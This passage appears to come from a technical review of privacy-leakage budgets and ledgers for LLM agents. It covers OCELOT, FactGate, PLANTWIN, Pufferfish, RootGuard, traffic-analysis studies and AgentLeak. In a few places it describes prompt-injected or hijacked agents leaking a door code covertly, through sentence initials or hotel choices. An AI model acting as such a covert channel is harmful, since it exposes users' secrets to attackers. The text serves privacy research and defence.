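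An average of 0.31 bits could mean a slight leak in every run, or complete disclosure of a 3-bit diagnosis in one run out of ten. None of OCELOT's runs exceeded 4 bits, but that doesn't rule out complete disclosure, because the diagnosis contains only 3 bits.

The measured leakage also excludes everything the agent sent to services the task required. If the clinic counts as a required service, the average omits the 2 bits from the booking and anything the assistant needlessly told the clinic. The ledger still counts these messages against the budget. The results therefore show that OCELOT leaked little to other recipients, but not how much it revealed to the required services.

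The rulebooks that set the costs also shaped the synthetic tasks, so results on those tasks could overstate OCELOT's performance. Xie and Li therefore tested it on 200 more human-written tasks, with realistic personal data and labels from independent annotators. Leakage doubled to 0.61 bits and task success fell to 85.4%, but OCELOT still did better on both than any other system they tested. The charges covered the measured leakage in 89.4% of cases, or 95.1% with the margin and the audit.

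They also removed one component at a time. An "escape" in the table is an attack that gets a wrongly labelled field past the verifier's checks.

| Version | Leakage | Tasks completed | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.31 bits | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| No patterns that require a label | 0.94 bits | 90.8% | 11.3% |
| No list of tool fields | 0.71 bits | 91.0% | 7.8% |
| No audit | 0.58 bits | 91.4% | 1.8% |
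| No second round of questions to the defender | 0.49 bits | 91.3% | 5.4% |
| No reinforcement learning for the defender | 0.34 bits | 83.7% | 2.6% |
| No top-risk default | 2.18 bits | 91.6% | 1.7% |

The top-risk default matters most. Without it, measured leakage exceeded 4 bits in 14.3% of runs, although the ledger still enforced its limit. The charges in those runs presumably stayed within the budget while the leakage exceeded it, a failure that the theorem can't rule out.

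### When the charges are too low

Xie and Li illustrate the ledger with an agent that buys a plane ticket. The airline needs the passenger's name, which counts as 1.2 bits, and date of birth, which counts as 1.4 bits, so the purchase uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. But if the date of birth is equally likely to be any of the 36,525 dates in a century, revealing it leaks 15.2 bits. An estimate of 1.4 bits would cover an exact date only if there were no more than two possible dates.

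The costs in this example are placeholders. The paper gives the final weights for recipients but not the final cost for each field. Still, other costs wouldn't remove the conflict. An accurate charge for an exact date of birth would be almost four times the whole budget, so the agent could never buy the ticket. Under a 4-bit limit, accurate charges permit exact disclosure only of secrets with 16 or fewer equally likely values.

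The audit uses the dependencies between fields declared in the rulebook to calculate an upper limit on what a recipient could infer. It has a similar restriction, allowing at most 16 values per variable, so a designer would have to group dates of birth, for example by decade. The audit would then treat a recipient who learns the exact day as no better informed than one who learns only the decade. Treating the date of birth as an authorised disclosure to the airline, outside the budget, would be more honest than recording it as a leak of 1.4 bits.

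Adding up the costs can also underestimate the total leakage. Suppose the assistant tells a house-sitter that the door code is the birthday of the user's sister, and later mentions that birthday when ordering flowers through the same person. The birthday alone reveals almost nothing about the code, but after the first message it reveals the code completely. As in the XOR example, the cost of the second message depends on the first. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which agents combine individually harmless tool results into a sensitive conclusion.

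Xie and Li assume in their main text that the parts of a message are independent once the secret is fixed, and they assign joint costs to a few declared pairs. They drop this assumption in the appendix, arguing that the test attackers had already seen the earlier parts when they scored each new one. This argument holds for combinations that resemble the calibration samples. But the cost table has only one entry for each operation and field, whatever the recipient has already read, so the cost of revealing a birthday stays the same even after the agent has explained what the birthday unlocks.

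The top-risk default applies only to parts that the defender has marked or that the list of tool fields covers, so other text may cost zero. In the plane ticket example, the defender finds nothing sensitive in the flight search, so the search costs zero. That is reasonable, but a request for "a hotel without flashing lights" would also cost zero if the defender missed the hint and no pattern matched it. A hijacked agent could also spell out the door code with the first letters of its sentences. Xie and Li write that the system drops any content its rules don't cover, but their example contradicts this.

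Hints of this kind are common. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran a shopping agent in pairs of situations that differed only in the user's private details. A second model, shown what the merchant saw, guessed which situation was the real one and was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was still right about 62% of the time when a model that checks for disclosures had found nothing wrong with the agent's messages. In one case, the user had mentioned a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

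*InferPriv* (2026) likewise finds that recipients learn substantially more from indirect cues than from direct disclosures. It reports that instructions to protect privacy reduce both kinds of leak but don't eliminate the indirect kind. Xie and Li do train their defender to recognise such cues, but when they tested OCELOT on types of task that were not in its training, leakage rose most in medical tasks, where the sensitive information is often implicit.

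### Counting facts

A ledger can avoid estimates by counting facts instead of measuring information. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) does this for agents that query a company database. Its ledger keeps three sets of facts for each task: the values in the answers, the stored data that the answers depend on, and the conditions and results of the queries. Each set has its own limit, and a fact counts only the first time it appears.

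Suppose a table lists the employee number, department and salary of five employees, three of whom work in sales. A query for the numbers and salaries of the sales staff returns six values but depends on twelve stored facts, because the ledger counts each of the three rows as well as the number, department and salary in it. The query also adds two facts of the third kind, one for the condition "department is sales" and one for the query with its result. Repeating the query adds no facts. Splitting it into separate queries for numbers and salaries adds only two more facts of the third kind. Sub-agents share the same ledger, so an agent can't increase its limits by delegating.

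This accounting is exact. In one test, Wu set each limit to 70% of the facts that a fixed series of 100 queries would use. FactGate refused the 37th query and released nothing new after that, while ordinary database permissions allowed all 100 queries.

A diagnosis and a door code each count as one fact, and Wu states that the counts don't estimate information or privacy loss. An agent can also learn a value without displaying it. Twenty questions that each halve the range of possible door codes would reveal the code. Each question adds a condition and a result, so the attack uses 40 of the 128 facts allowed by default. Wu notes that the full limit is enough to recover a 64-bit value.

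Refusals reveal information too, because they show whether a query would have touched more new facts than the budget had left. By default, an agent can collect up to 128 of these one-bit signals per task. FactGate therefore limits how much of a database an agent can copy, but it offers little protection for a single short secret.

FactGate also restricts the agent's queries. It could process 22 of 40 test queries that a language model had written. New queries took 22 to 144 times as long with FactGate as without it.

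### Disclosure points

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that gives each file a points budget. The cloud model that plans the agent's work sees only a short description of each file, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, such as "document, requirements specification, recent, restricted". Revealing a file's type uses 0.5 points, its role 2 points and each link to another file 3 points. A program on the user's device adds up the points and withholds further details about a file once it reaches its limit.

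Yu and colleagues chose the points by judging how identifying each detail is, and they don't present the budget as a full information-theoretic guarantee. Their appendix proves limits on how well an observer can link files across sessions and on how much repeated disclosures reveal in total. But the proofs assume that each detail is assigned at least as many points as the natural logarithm of the number of values it can distinguish. There are six types of file, so the type would need at least ln 6, or about 1.8 points, but it is assigned only 0.5.

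Their own experiment shows that this matters. An attacker tried to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time, and knowing only the type raised this to 33.5%. That is a factor of five, or 1.6 nats, for a detail that counts for 0.5 points. Adding the file's role raised the success rate to 78.6%, and the full description raised it to 94.1%. Because the vocabulary is fixed, a designer could count the possible values, as in the last section, instead of estimating points.

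When Yu and colleagues ran 58 tasks in a single session, the agent used up the disclosure budgets in all ten areas of work they tested, and the system excluded eight files entirely. Average plan quality hardly changed, falling from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for coding tasks, which used the same files repeatedly, fell from 0.753 to 0.520. No password or other planted secret reached the cloud, because the fixed vocabulary cannot express a password. The result would have been the same without a budget.

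### Why tests can't establish a ceiling

A successful attack proves that a system leaks at least as much as the attacker learned, but a better attacker might learn more, even from a system that has withstood earlier attacks. Leakage measured through attacks is therefore a lower bound, while a budget requires an upper bound.

For the pairs of situations that He and colleagues study, an attacker's advantage is twice the success rate minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly. They prove that no attacker's advantage can exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event the observer could see. The ideal attacker reaches this limit, but any other attacker may fall short by an unknown amount.

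They also trained an agent to behave the same way in both situations. For each run, a fixed language model estimates how much more likely the observer's view is in the true situation than in the false one, and the agent loses reward when this ratio is high. In tasks that required a conversation with the store's assistant, training reduced a test attacker's advantage from 0.81 to 0.03. The share of tasks the agent completed also rose from 59% to 84%. He and colleagues prove that the reward limits what every observer can learn, but the proof requires the exact ratio, while training uses the model's estimate. An observer that detects patterns the model misses could still gain an advantage above 0.03.

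Testing several attackers helps, but the result still depends on which ones the researchers choose. *MNC* (2026), which studies messages between agents, scores a system by the largest leakage that any attacker in a given set achieves. Adding an attacker to the set can raise that score but not lower it.

Estimates from a critic network, like the one in Asif and Amiri's training, have the same limitation. If the critic gives each pair of a secret and an output a score *T*, the Shannon leakage in nats is at least

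average of *T* over real pairs − ln( average of e^*T* over shuffled pairs ).

The best possible critic makes this expression equal the true leakage, and every other critic gives a lower value. For the clinic's bookings, a critic that recognises which diagnoses belong to which department gives the full 2 bits. One that recognises only neurology bookings gives 0.5 bits, and one that scores every pair the same gives 0. With a limited number of samples, random error can push the estimate above the true leakage, so the estimate isn't a reliable lower bound.

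Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited test can miss. They trained versions of two Qwen3 models to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and to refuse to reveal them. They tested 48 combinations of secret and model version on each of 4,096 prompts, and 30 of the combinations leaked the secret at least once.

An auditor who tried 256 of these prompts at random would, on average, have missed every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking cases. Thirteen of the 30 leaked on seven prompts or fewer, and when seven prompts leak, a random sample of 256 has a 64% chance of missing them all. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor needs to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it. If 256 random prompts reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident only that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak.

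OCELOT's calibration holds back about 100 messages for each operation and field. Even if the charge covered the measured leakage in all 100, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that failures occur at most once in a million messages, the designer would need about three million tests without a failure. That result would still apply only to the attackers tested and to messages like those in the sample, and a hijacked agent can choose messages unlike any of them.

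Inspecting the model doesn't solve the problem in general. Feng and Stiller prove that certifying that a model won't leak on any permitted prompt is co-NP-complete, even with a full description of the model and no randomness in its output. No known method can do this quickly for every model, although anyone can confirm that a particular prompt causes a leak by running it. They also find restricted model designs for which certification is fast. They point out that a trusted filter can guarantee safety by replacing every output that meets a fixed definition of a leak, but only against leaks the definition covers.

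Even a complete test covers only the prompts on its list and the conditions under which the model ran. One of Feng and Stiller's models did not reveal its secret on any of 4,096 prompts when they ran them one at a time. When they ran the same prompts in batches of eight, the model revealed the secret on one prompt. A separate search with other kinds of prompts also recovered it.

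## What counts as the secret: linked facts, background knowledge and the unit of protection

Suppose the assistant never mentions the diagnosis. It orders topiramate from the pharmacy, adds a Thursday afternoon clinic appointment to a calendar that colleagues can read, and cancels the hire car for the user's trip while keeping the flights and the hotel. Doctors prescribe topiramate to treat epilepsy and to prevent migraine, so the order narrows the eight possible diagnoses to two. If only neurology sees patients on Thursday afternoons, the calendar entry narrows them to the same two. People with epilepsy often have to stop driving, so the cancelled car suggests epilepsy rather than migraine.

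Suppose that 80% of users with epilepsy cancel the car, compared with 5% of users with any other diagnosis. For the travel site, the cancellation alone raises the probability of epilepsy from 12.5% to 70%. For a company with trackers on both the travel site and the pharmacy's site, it rises to 94%. A ledger that counts only releases of the diagnosis field would record zero bits for all three actions.

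Such a ledger works only if a designer can name the protected value in advance and separate it from the rest of the data. Counting outputs doesn't require this, but a limit low enough to protect a 3-bit diagnosis would leave the agent very few choices. A budget that allows more choices has to specify which releases reveal something about which secret.

Deleting the sensitive entry doesn't solve the problem either. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (Massny, Bitar and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of yes-or-no records in which each record depends on the one before. Suppose a log records whether the user was at a hospital each day. With the probabilities from the paper's numerical example, the chance of a hospital day is 1% after an ordinary day and 20% after another hospital day. The user deletes Monday's entry. If Tuesday's entry shows a hospital visit, the odds of a visit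 on Monday rise by a factor of 20. The factor is 4 if the only visible entry is a visit on Wednesday, and 1.6 if it is a visit on Thursday.

If the system also hid the nearby hospital days but no others, every gap would indicate a visit. So the best method Massny and colleagues found for hiding entries one at a time also hides some ordinary days at random. Once the entries are far enough from Monday, it releases them in full. To use this method, the system must know how strongly each day depends on the one before.

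### No protection against all background knowledge

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that no useful release can protect against every link an observer might know about. This is called the no-free-lunch argument. A useful release must let readers distinguish at least two possible datasets. If an observer already knows that a secret is true in one and false in the other, the release reveals the secret to that observer. For example, if someone knows that Bob caught flu if and only if there was an epidemic, a count of the city's flu cases reveals whether Bob had flu. Such knowledge is strange, but a guarantee against all background knowledge must cover it. Kifer and Machanavajjhala write in *Pufferfish* that a privacy definition without any assumptions allows little more than releasing nothing.

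Their 2011 example of correlated records is more realistic. Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. Someone asks how many people at the address are ill, and the system adds Laplace noise that gives each person's record ε-differential privacy. The noise is meant to hide a change of one in the count, but here the count is either 0 or 10, so the answer can multiply the odds that Bob is ill by e^(10ε). At ε = 1 that is a factor of about 22,000, while the guarantee for a single record allows only 2.7. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, an observer who guesses that Bob is ill whenever the noisy count is above five, and healthy otherwise, is right 99.7% of the time.

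Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* treats correlation as a weakness of differential privacy. Defenders reply that differential privacy guarantees only to hide the effect of one person's participation, and that the guarantee holds here. If Bob had withheld his record, the count would have been 0 or 9, and the observer would still have been right 99.4% of the time.

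Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, accept that the guarantee holds but question whether it is meaningful in such cases. A dataset without Bob's record isn't a safe point of comparison for him if it still contains his relatives' records. Removing every record that his illness could affect would make the comparison safe, but a release that looked the same with and without all those records would be useless.

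The defenders' reply works better for a survey than for the assistant. People can choose whether to take part in a survey, and differential privacy makes taking part nearly harmless. The assistant's user has no such choice, because the whole file is about one person. If neighbouring datasets differ only in the diagnosis field, the cancelled car is the same in both, so announcing the cancellation has zero privacy loss. If they differ in the whole file, the guarantee covers the car, the prescription and the appointment, but then the assistant can't arrange any of them exactly.

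### Naming the secrets and the attacker's beliefs

Machanavajjhala (2012), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, presents correlations as a case for privacy definitions designed for a particular domain. Pufferfish is a framework for writing such definitions. It requires an expert on the data to specify:

- the potential secrets, which are statements such as "the user has epilepsy"
- pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart
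- a set of probability distributions over the data, each describing what one possible attacker believes.

A system satisfies the definition if, for every output, every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, and every belief θ under which both are possible,

P(output | *s*₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(output | *s*₂, θ),

and the same holds with *s*₁ and *s*₂ swapped. An output can then multiply the attacker's odds between the two secrets by at most e^ε.

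This resembles differential privacy, except that the probabilities also include the attacker's uncertainty about the data, so links between facts affect ε. In the example, users with epilepsy are 16 times as likely to cancel the car as users with migraine. If the set of beliefs includes this link, releasing the cancellation has an ε of ln 16, or about 2.8.

The choice of pairs determines what the system may reveal. Kifer and Machanavajjhala suggest pairing "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but not "Bob is healthy" with "Bob is not healthy". A release may then reveal that Bob is ill, but not which disease he has. Similarly, treating only diagnoses within the same department as neighbours permits the clinic booking.

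The choice of beliefs is harder. Bai and colleagues note that Pufferfish becomes ordinary differential privacy if the set contains every distribution in which the records are independent. If the set contains every distribution, the no-free-lunch argument applies. Choosing a set between these two depends on the expert's judgement. A designer who doesn't know that people with epilepsy often stop driving might list only beliefs in which the car and the diagnosis are unrelated, and Pufferfish would give the cancellation an ε of zero. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that leaving out reasonable beliefs produces a bad privacy definition.

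### Why Pufferfish guarantees may not add up

A ledger also has to add up the losses from several releases. Bai and colleagues construct systems that leak nothing under Pufferfish when run once but can reveal everything when run twice.

The assistant could use one of their constructions. Suppose the user has epilepsy, migraine, psoriasis or eczema, all equally likely, and the secret is whether the disease is neurological or a skin disease. The assistant sends one disease of each kind, one of which is the true diagnosis and the other a random decoy. After the message "epilepsy, psoriasis", both are equally likely to be true, so the message has an ε of zero for this secret. But if the assistant repeats the procedure and sends "epilepsy, eczema", the recipient knows that the user has epilepsy, because only the decoy can change. Each repeat has an even chance of exposing the diagnosis, so exposure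 takes three messages on average, including the first.

Protecting more secrets doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the file holds three secrets, A, B and C, which are independent yes-or-no facts with even odds. In each run, the system randomly chooses whether to state which of B and C have the same answer as A, or whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Either message alone leaves each fact at 50%, but anyone who receives both can work out all three. Bai and colleagues show that adding more beliefs close to the designer's best guess can also fail.

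They also prove that a condition much like differential privacy would prevent such failures. A system has to satisfy this condition if the values of ε must add up over any series of runs and the guarantee must survive any later processing of the outputs. For each dataset in which *s*₁ is true, there must be one in which *s*₂ is true such that no output is more than e^ε times as likely under the *s*₁ dataset as under the *s*₂ dataset. The decoy system fails because it can never output "epilepsy, psoriasis" for a user with eczema, or "epilepsy, eczema" for a user with psoriasis.

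Bai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with algorithms that are differentially private for each entry in a table. They convert each algorithm's ε into a Pufferfish ε, which depends on how strongly the entries influence one another, and the converted values add up. A ledger could use this method to cover linked facts in noisy releases, but not in exact ones such as an order for topiramate.

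### Secrets in ordinary language

Someone using Pufferfish still has to write down the secrets. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that this is impossible for most ordinary text. Their paper is about training language models on people's messages, but an agent that reads an inbox faces the same difficulty.

They start from the standard that a system preserves privacy only if it reveals a secret in the right contexts and to the right people. Meeting that standard requires knowing which information belongs to the secret, whose secret it is and who may know it. They argue that natural language gives none of these a fixed answer:

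- *Boundary:* Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob asks who will get custody of the children. Deleting Alice's message leaves Bob's question, which reveals much the same thing.
- *Owner:* An employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. The number was hers, but it appeared in his email.
- *Audience:* About 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about shell companies, for a year before publication. The papers stayed sensitive although hundreds of people knew about them.

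The existing tools need these answers in advance. A filter needs a description of what to remove, and differential privacy needs a definition of one record. If a record is everything one person wrote, removing Alice's messages leaves Bob's, which may contain the same secret. If *k* people write about the same secret, the ε for the secret is *k* times the ε for one person, even though the secret may be just as sensitive. Brown and colleagues conclude that neither tool can guarantee privacy for language in general, and that developers should train models only on text intended for the public.

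That conclusion doesn't help an agent's user, who wants the agent to work with private data. But the argument about boundaries, owners and audiences still applies. Suppose the user's sister writes, "Glad the seizures have stopped. Dad's never did." Her message contains the user's diagnosis in someone else's words. It also contains information about their father, which a budget for the user's secrets doesn't cover. Better models may recognise more of these hints, but Brown and colleagues point out that the text sometimes lacks the context needed to recognise a secret, so even a human reader would miss it.

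Brown and colleagues concede that differential privacy is useful for structured data, such as a table in which each person contributes one record with a diagnosis. That concession supports the strongest reply to their argument, because agents do much of their work through tools that accept structured data. A tool's schema lists the fields it accepts and their types. If the clinic's booking tool takes only a department, a date and a choice of morning or afternoon, a designer can list everything the agent could send and calculate what each combination reveals. Schemas can also describe how values depend on one another. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that computes body mass index from height and weight.

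The reply works for bookings and for forms without a free-text box, but not for messages. A schema also limits only what the agent can send, not what a recipient can infer. For example, "Thursday afternoon" is a valid entry in the booking tool, but it still reveals the department.

### Adding noise once

Anshumaan and colleagues use known formulas to control one kind of link. A patient's agent might send laboratory values to a diagnostic service that may also try to reconstruct them. The usual defence adds fresh noise to every answer, but the service can average out much of that noise by asking for the same value 16 times. It can get further clues by asking for values computed from the same measurement.

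Noise on a computed value can also protect the original measurement much less than its ε suggests. For example, if *x* ranges from 1 to 100, a change from 1 to 2 is about a hundredth of the range. But 1/*x* falls from 1 to 0.5, which is about half of its range, so noise that hides small changes in 1/*x* doesn't hide this one. Anshumaan and colleagues calculate that the privacy loss can be about 100 times higher in this case.

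The RootGuard system adds noise to each original value, or root, only once. It stores the noisy roots and computes every later answer from them alone, so repeated questions get the same answer and computed values add no privacy loss.

The simulations compared three methods: fresh noise for every answer, noise added once with the budget split equally among the roots, and noise added once with more of the budget for roots that matter more to the result. The methods ranked in the same order with each of the three types of random noise tested. The task was to calculate eight clinical indices, such as a score for liver scarring, using data from a US health survey.

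They then ran 21,600 sessions in which a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, held a patient's values and answered the service's questions through the privacy tools. The sessions covered eight indices, 100 patients for each index, the three methods, three conversation lengths and three values of ε. The table shows the error in the clinical index for the middle length at ε = 0.1. The last two columns come from a separate simulation and show an attacker's average error in reconstructing the roots, so higher numbers there mean better privacy.

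| Method | Error in clinical index | Attacker's error, 1 query | Attacker's error, 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for every answer | 22.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| Noise once, equal split | 10.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Noise once, weighted split | 7.6% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

Anshumaan and colleagues say that longer conversations make RootGuard more accurate while its privacy stays constant, but their tests show these two effects only separately. In the sessions, RootGuard received the whole budget that fresh noise would have used over the conversation. Longer conversations therefore meant less noise on each root, which improved accuracy but reduced privacy. In the attack simulation, the noise on each root stayed the same, so extra queries didn't reduce privacy, but they didn't improve accuracy either. The accuracy comparison also assumes that the service uses only the latest noisy copy of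 each value. A service that averaged the copies, as the attacker does, would get better results from fresh noise.

The guarantee is also weaker than "ε = 0.1" may suggest. RootGuard divides each value's range into 1,000 points, and ε applies to values one step apart. For values 100 steps apart, the bound on the privacy loss is 10, so the noise hides small differences but not whether a reading is normal or alarming. The service could therefore still usually place patients in the right risk class. On a scale that counts a near miss as half an error, the error rate was 7.3% with the weighted split and 19.2% with fresh noise. This is a good result if the user wants to hide the exact readings, but it means RootGuard has helped to reveal the diagnosis if that is the secret.

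RootGuard also assumes that the agent recognises every root correctly, and the tests covered only numerical values. It handles links that follow a formula, but no formula computes the topiramate order or the cancelled car from the diagnosis. RootGuard would therefore treat them as separate roots, and the recipient could still combine them.

### Better observers and old prices

How much a recipient learns from linked facts depends on how well the recipient can draw inferences. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues measured this ability in language models using real Reddit profiles. From users' comments, GPT-4 inferred attributes such as location, income and sex with about 85% accuracy on its first guess and about 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The shopping tests by He and colleagues showed that models can also infer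 private details from an agent's messages.

Leakage estimates calibrated on test attackers are too low if the recipient can infer more than those attackers did. Suppose a test attacker sees the cancelled car and raises its probability of epilepsy from 12.5% to only 25%, so the ledger records 1 bit. A recipient that knows how often people with epilepsy stop driving would raise it to 70%, a leak of 2.5 bits. With a 2-bit budget, the ledger would permit the cancellation and show 1 bit remaining, although the true leakage exceeded the budget.

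Brown and colleagues warn that inference attacks only improve, and correcting the leakage estimates later can't protect messages the agent has already sent. The travel site can keep its records and analyse them again with next year's model. Limits based on counting outputs or on differential privacy don't have this problem, because they hold against even the best possible observer.

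## Channels the ledger does not see

A ledger's total is an upper limit on leakage only if every path from the secret to the observer passes through the ledger. If the secret also leaks by another path, the total is too low. This happened in the speculative-decoding tests, where the planted code reached the cloud in rejected drafts but never appeared in an answer.

Suppose the assistant books the neurology appointment, and the ledger counts 2 bits for the clinic. The assistant also opens three web pages about epilepsy and driving, saves the note "seizures, no early flights" for next time, and hands the whole file to a sub-agent that looks for hotels. The software writes every step to a log on a hosted service, but the ledger still shows 2 bits because it doesn't count any of these disclosures.

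### What each path reveals

An agent's behaviour can reveal private information even if none of its messages contains any. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the capacity of six signals that a website can observe. The first six rows of the table use these formulas, and the last three cover records that the agent system keeps or passes on.

| Path | What it can reveal | Can a ledger count it? |
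|---|---|---|
| Making a call or not | Whether some condition in the file holds | Yes, 1 bit |
| Choice of tool, page or recipient | The subject of the task | Yes, log₂ *k* bits for *k* options |
| Number of calls | How much work the task needed | Yes, log₂ *k* bits for *k* possible totals |
| Order of calls | What matters most to the user | Yes, log₂ *m*! bits for *m* calls |
| Timing | What kind of work came between calls | Only with fixed time slots: log₂ *b* bits for *b* slots |
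| Message length | The topic, or the length of a name | Only with fixed sizes: log₂ *b* bits for *b* sizes |
| Log files | Often the file itself and the model's reasoning about it | Rarely, because they contain free text |
| Persistent memory | Facts from earlier tasks | Only if the ledger covers later sessions too |
| Messages between agents | Often the whole task | Only if they have a fixed format |

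These signals combine. Suppose a request can go to any of 16 pages, in any of 8 time slots, with any of 4 lengths. That makes 512 possible observations, or 9 bits. A ledger that counts only the choice of page records 4 bits. After three such requests, it has recorded 12 bits, but the requests could have carried 27, which is more than the whole door code contains.

A leakage budget can itself leak information, because an agent can reveal something by stopping or refusing. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several users share a limit, decisions made under it can reveal earlier users' requests.

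Liang and colleagues also tested how much a hostile website can infer from an agent's choices. They ran four web-using agents with three models on 500 StackExchange questions and 378 turns of conversation with invented users. The website received only requests for its own pages. These were enough to reconstruct the concepts in the questions with an average F1 score of 0.89 and facts about the invented users with a score of 0.80. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true items found. The scores exclude the 6% of question runs and 17% of conversation runs in which the site couldn't follow the agent's choices.

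None of the four existing defences tested lowered these scores by more than 0.03. One was FIDES, whose guarantee of explicit secrecy doesn't cover which action the agent chooses. The other three check for suspicious text or for actions that don't fit the task, but here the agent visited relevant pages and sent no private text.

### Encrypted traffic

A designer may not think of an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi network as an observer, because the agent addresses no messages to them. Encryption hides the text of a message from them but not its length or timing. Most chat services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so these observers can see the size of each piece and the pause before it.

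In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone observing encrypted traffic can recognise a conversation's topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. Adding random padding, sending several tokens at once and inserting fake packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures.

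Agents produce more traffic than chatbots because they call the model repeatedly. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could recognise which agents someone uses and infer personal attributes from that. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier given only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model identified the kind of task 85% or 86% of the time, depending on how the team was organised, compared with 10% for guessing.

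They then removed every feature based on size, as perfect padding would. The classifier still identified the task correctly 54% to 59% of the time, because different tasks produce different rhythms of calls and pauses. If all ten tasks are equally likely, 54% corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of at least 2.4 bits, out of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task.

These experiments made the observer's job easier in some ways. The classifier trained on labelled examples of the same ten kinds of task, all the agents used the same small model, and the tasks were very different from one another. Telling a neurology booking from a dermatology booking would probably be harder. But the observer could identify the task 66.5% to 78% of the time from the traffic of just one agent in the team.

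### Memory, logs and messages between agents

Other paths stay inside the agent system, at least at first. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often private data travels along them. The researchers wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, each with a file that typically held 29 private fields, of which the task needed about three. Five models performed every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a helper. The study counted a leak whenever a field appeared somewhere the task didn't require it.

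| Where the field appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output, but the coordinator often passed the helper far more information than it needed. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private information leaked in the messages or the memory but not in the output. This is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss. Such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak.

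In a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks. The logs contained such data even more often, because they also recorded the models' reasoning. All five models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

Only some of this counts as leakage under a budget. If both agents run on the user's own device, a message between them reaches no sink, so no outsider learns anything. The message becomes a release if the helper runs on another company's service or an outsider can read the log. The ledger therefore has to follow the trusted boundary, which moves when a designer adds a hosted helper or a hosted log.

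Filtering the final output had no effect on the internal messages. In a test on 120 tasks, a prototype that also filtered messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% of runs. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some helpers needed the data that the filter removed.

Memory can also leak directly to someone who talks to the agent. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract private data from four agents, using five models and 30 prompts per trial. Two of the agents had memories of past interactions, one retrieved documents and one called tools. The agents with memories revealed every record they had retrieved, in every attempt and with every model. The document agent revealed at least one private item in 80% to 98% of attempts, but revealed everything it had retrieved in at most 21%. The researchers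 also read 200 outputs from across the tests and found private information in 100 of them. An automatic search for exact matches had missed 12 of those 100 because the agent had paraphrased.

Memory causes a further problem for a ledger because one remembered fact can end up in several places. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a review of 180 sources on agents that learn from a user over time, describes a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction. The company hosting the memory can see when the assistant reads it, the booking service sees which times the assistant avoids, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary. The restriction may also have shaped the assistant's instructions to itself or a reusable routine. Deleting the original record leaves all of these copies in place.

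Copies of a fact also weaken differential privacy, as happens when several people write about the same secret, and δ grows even faster than ε. By Lin and colleagues' formula, if each record is protected with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, a fact that appears in five records has an ε of 5 and a δ of about one in 12,000. A ledger can use this conversion only if it records where the copies are. In the running example, the saved note "seizures, no early flights" has to carry the same label as the diagnosis. Otherwise the assistant could read the note in a later session and send it to the travel site without it counting against the budget.

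### When the agent may be working for the attacker

Security researchers distinguish side channels, which leak information by accident, from covert channels, which a sender uses deliberately. Prompt injection can turn a side channel into a covert one. An agent that picks hotels by price reveals little through its choices, but hidden instructions on a web page could make it choose according to the door code. The list of hotels and the ledger would look the same in both cases.

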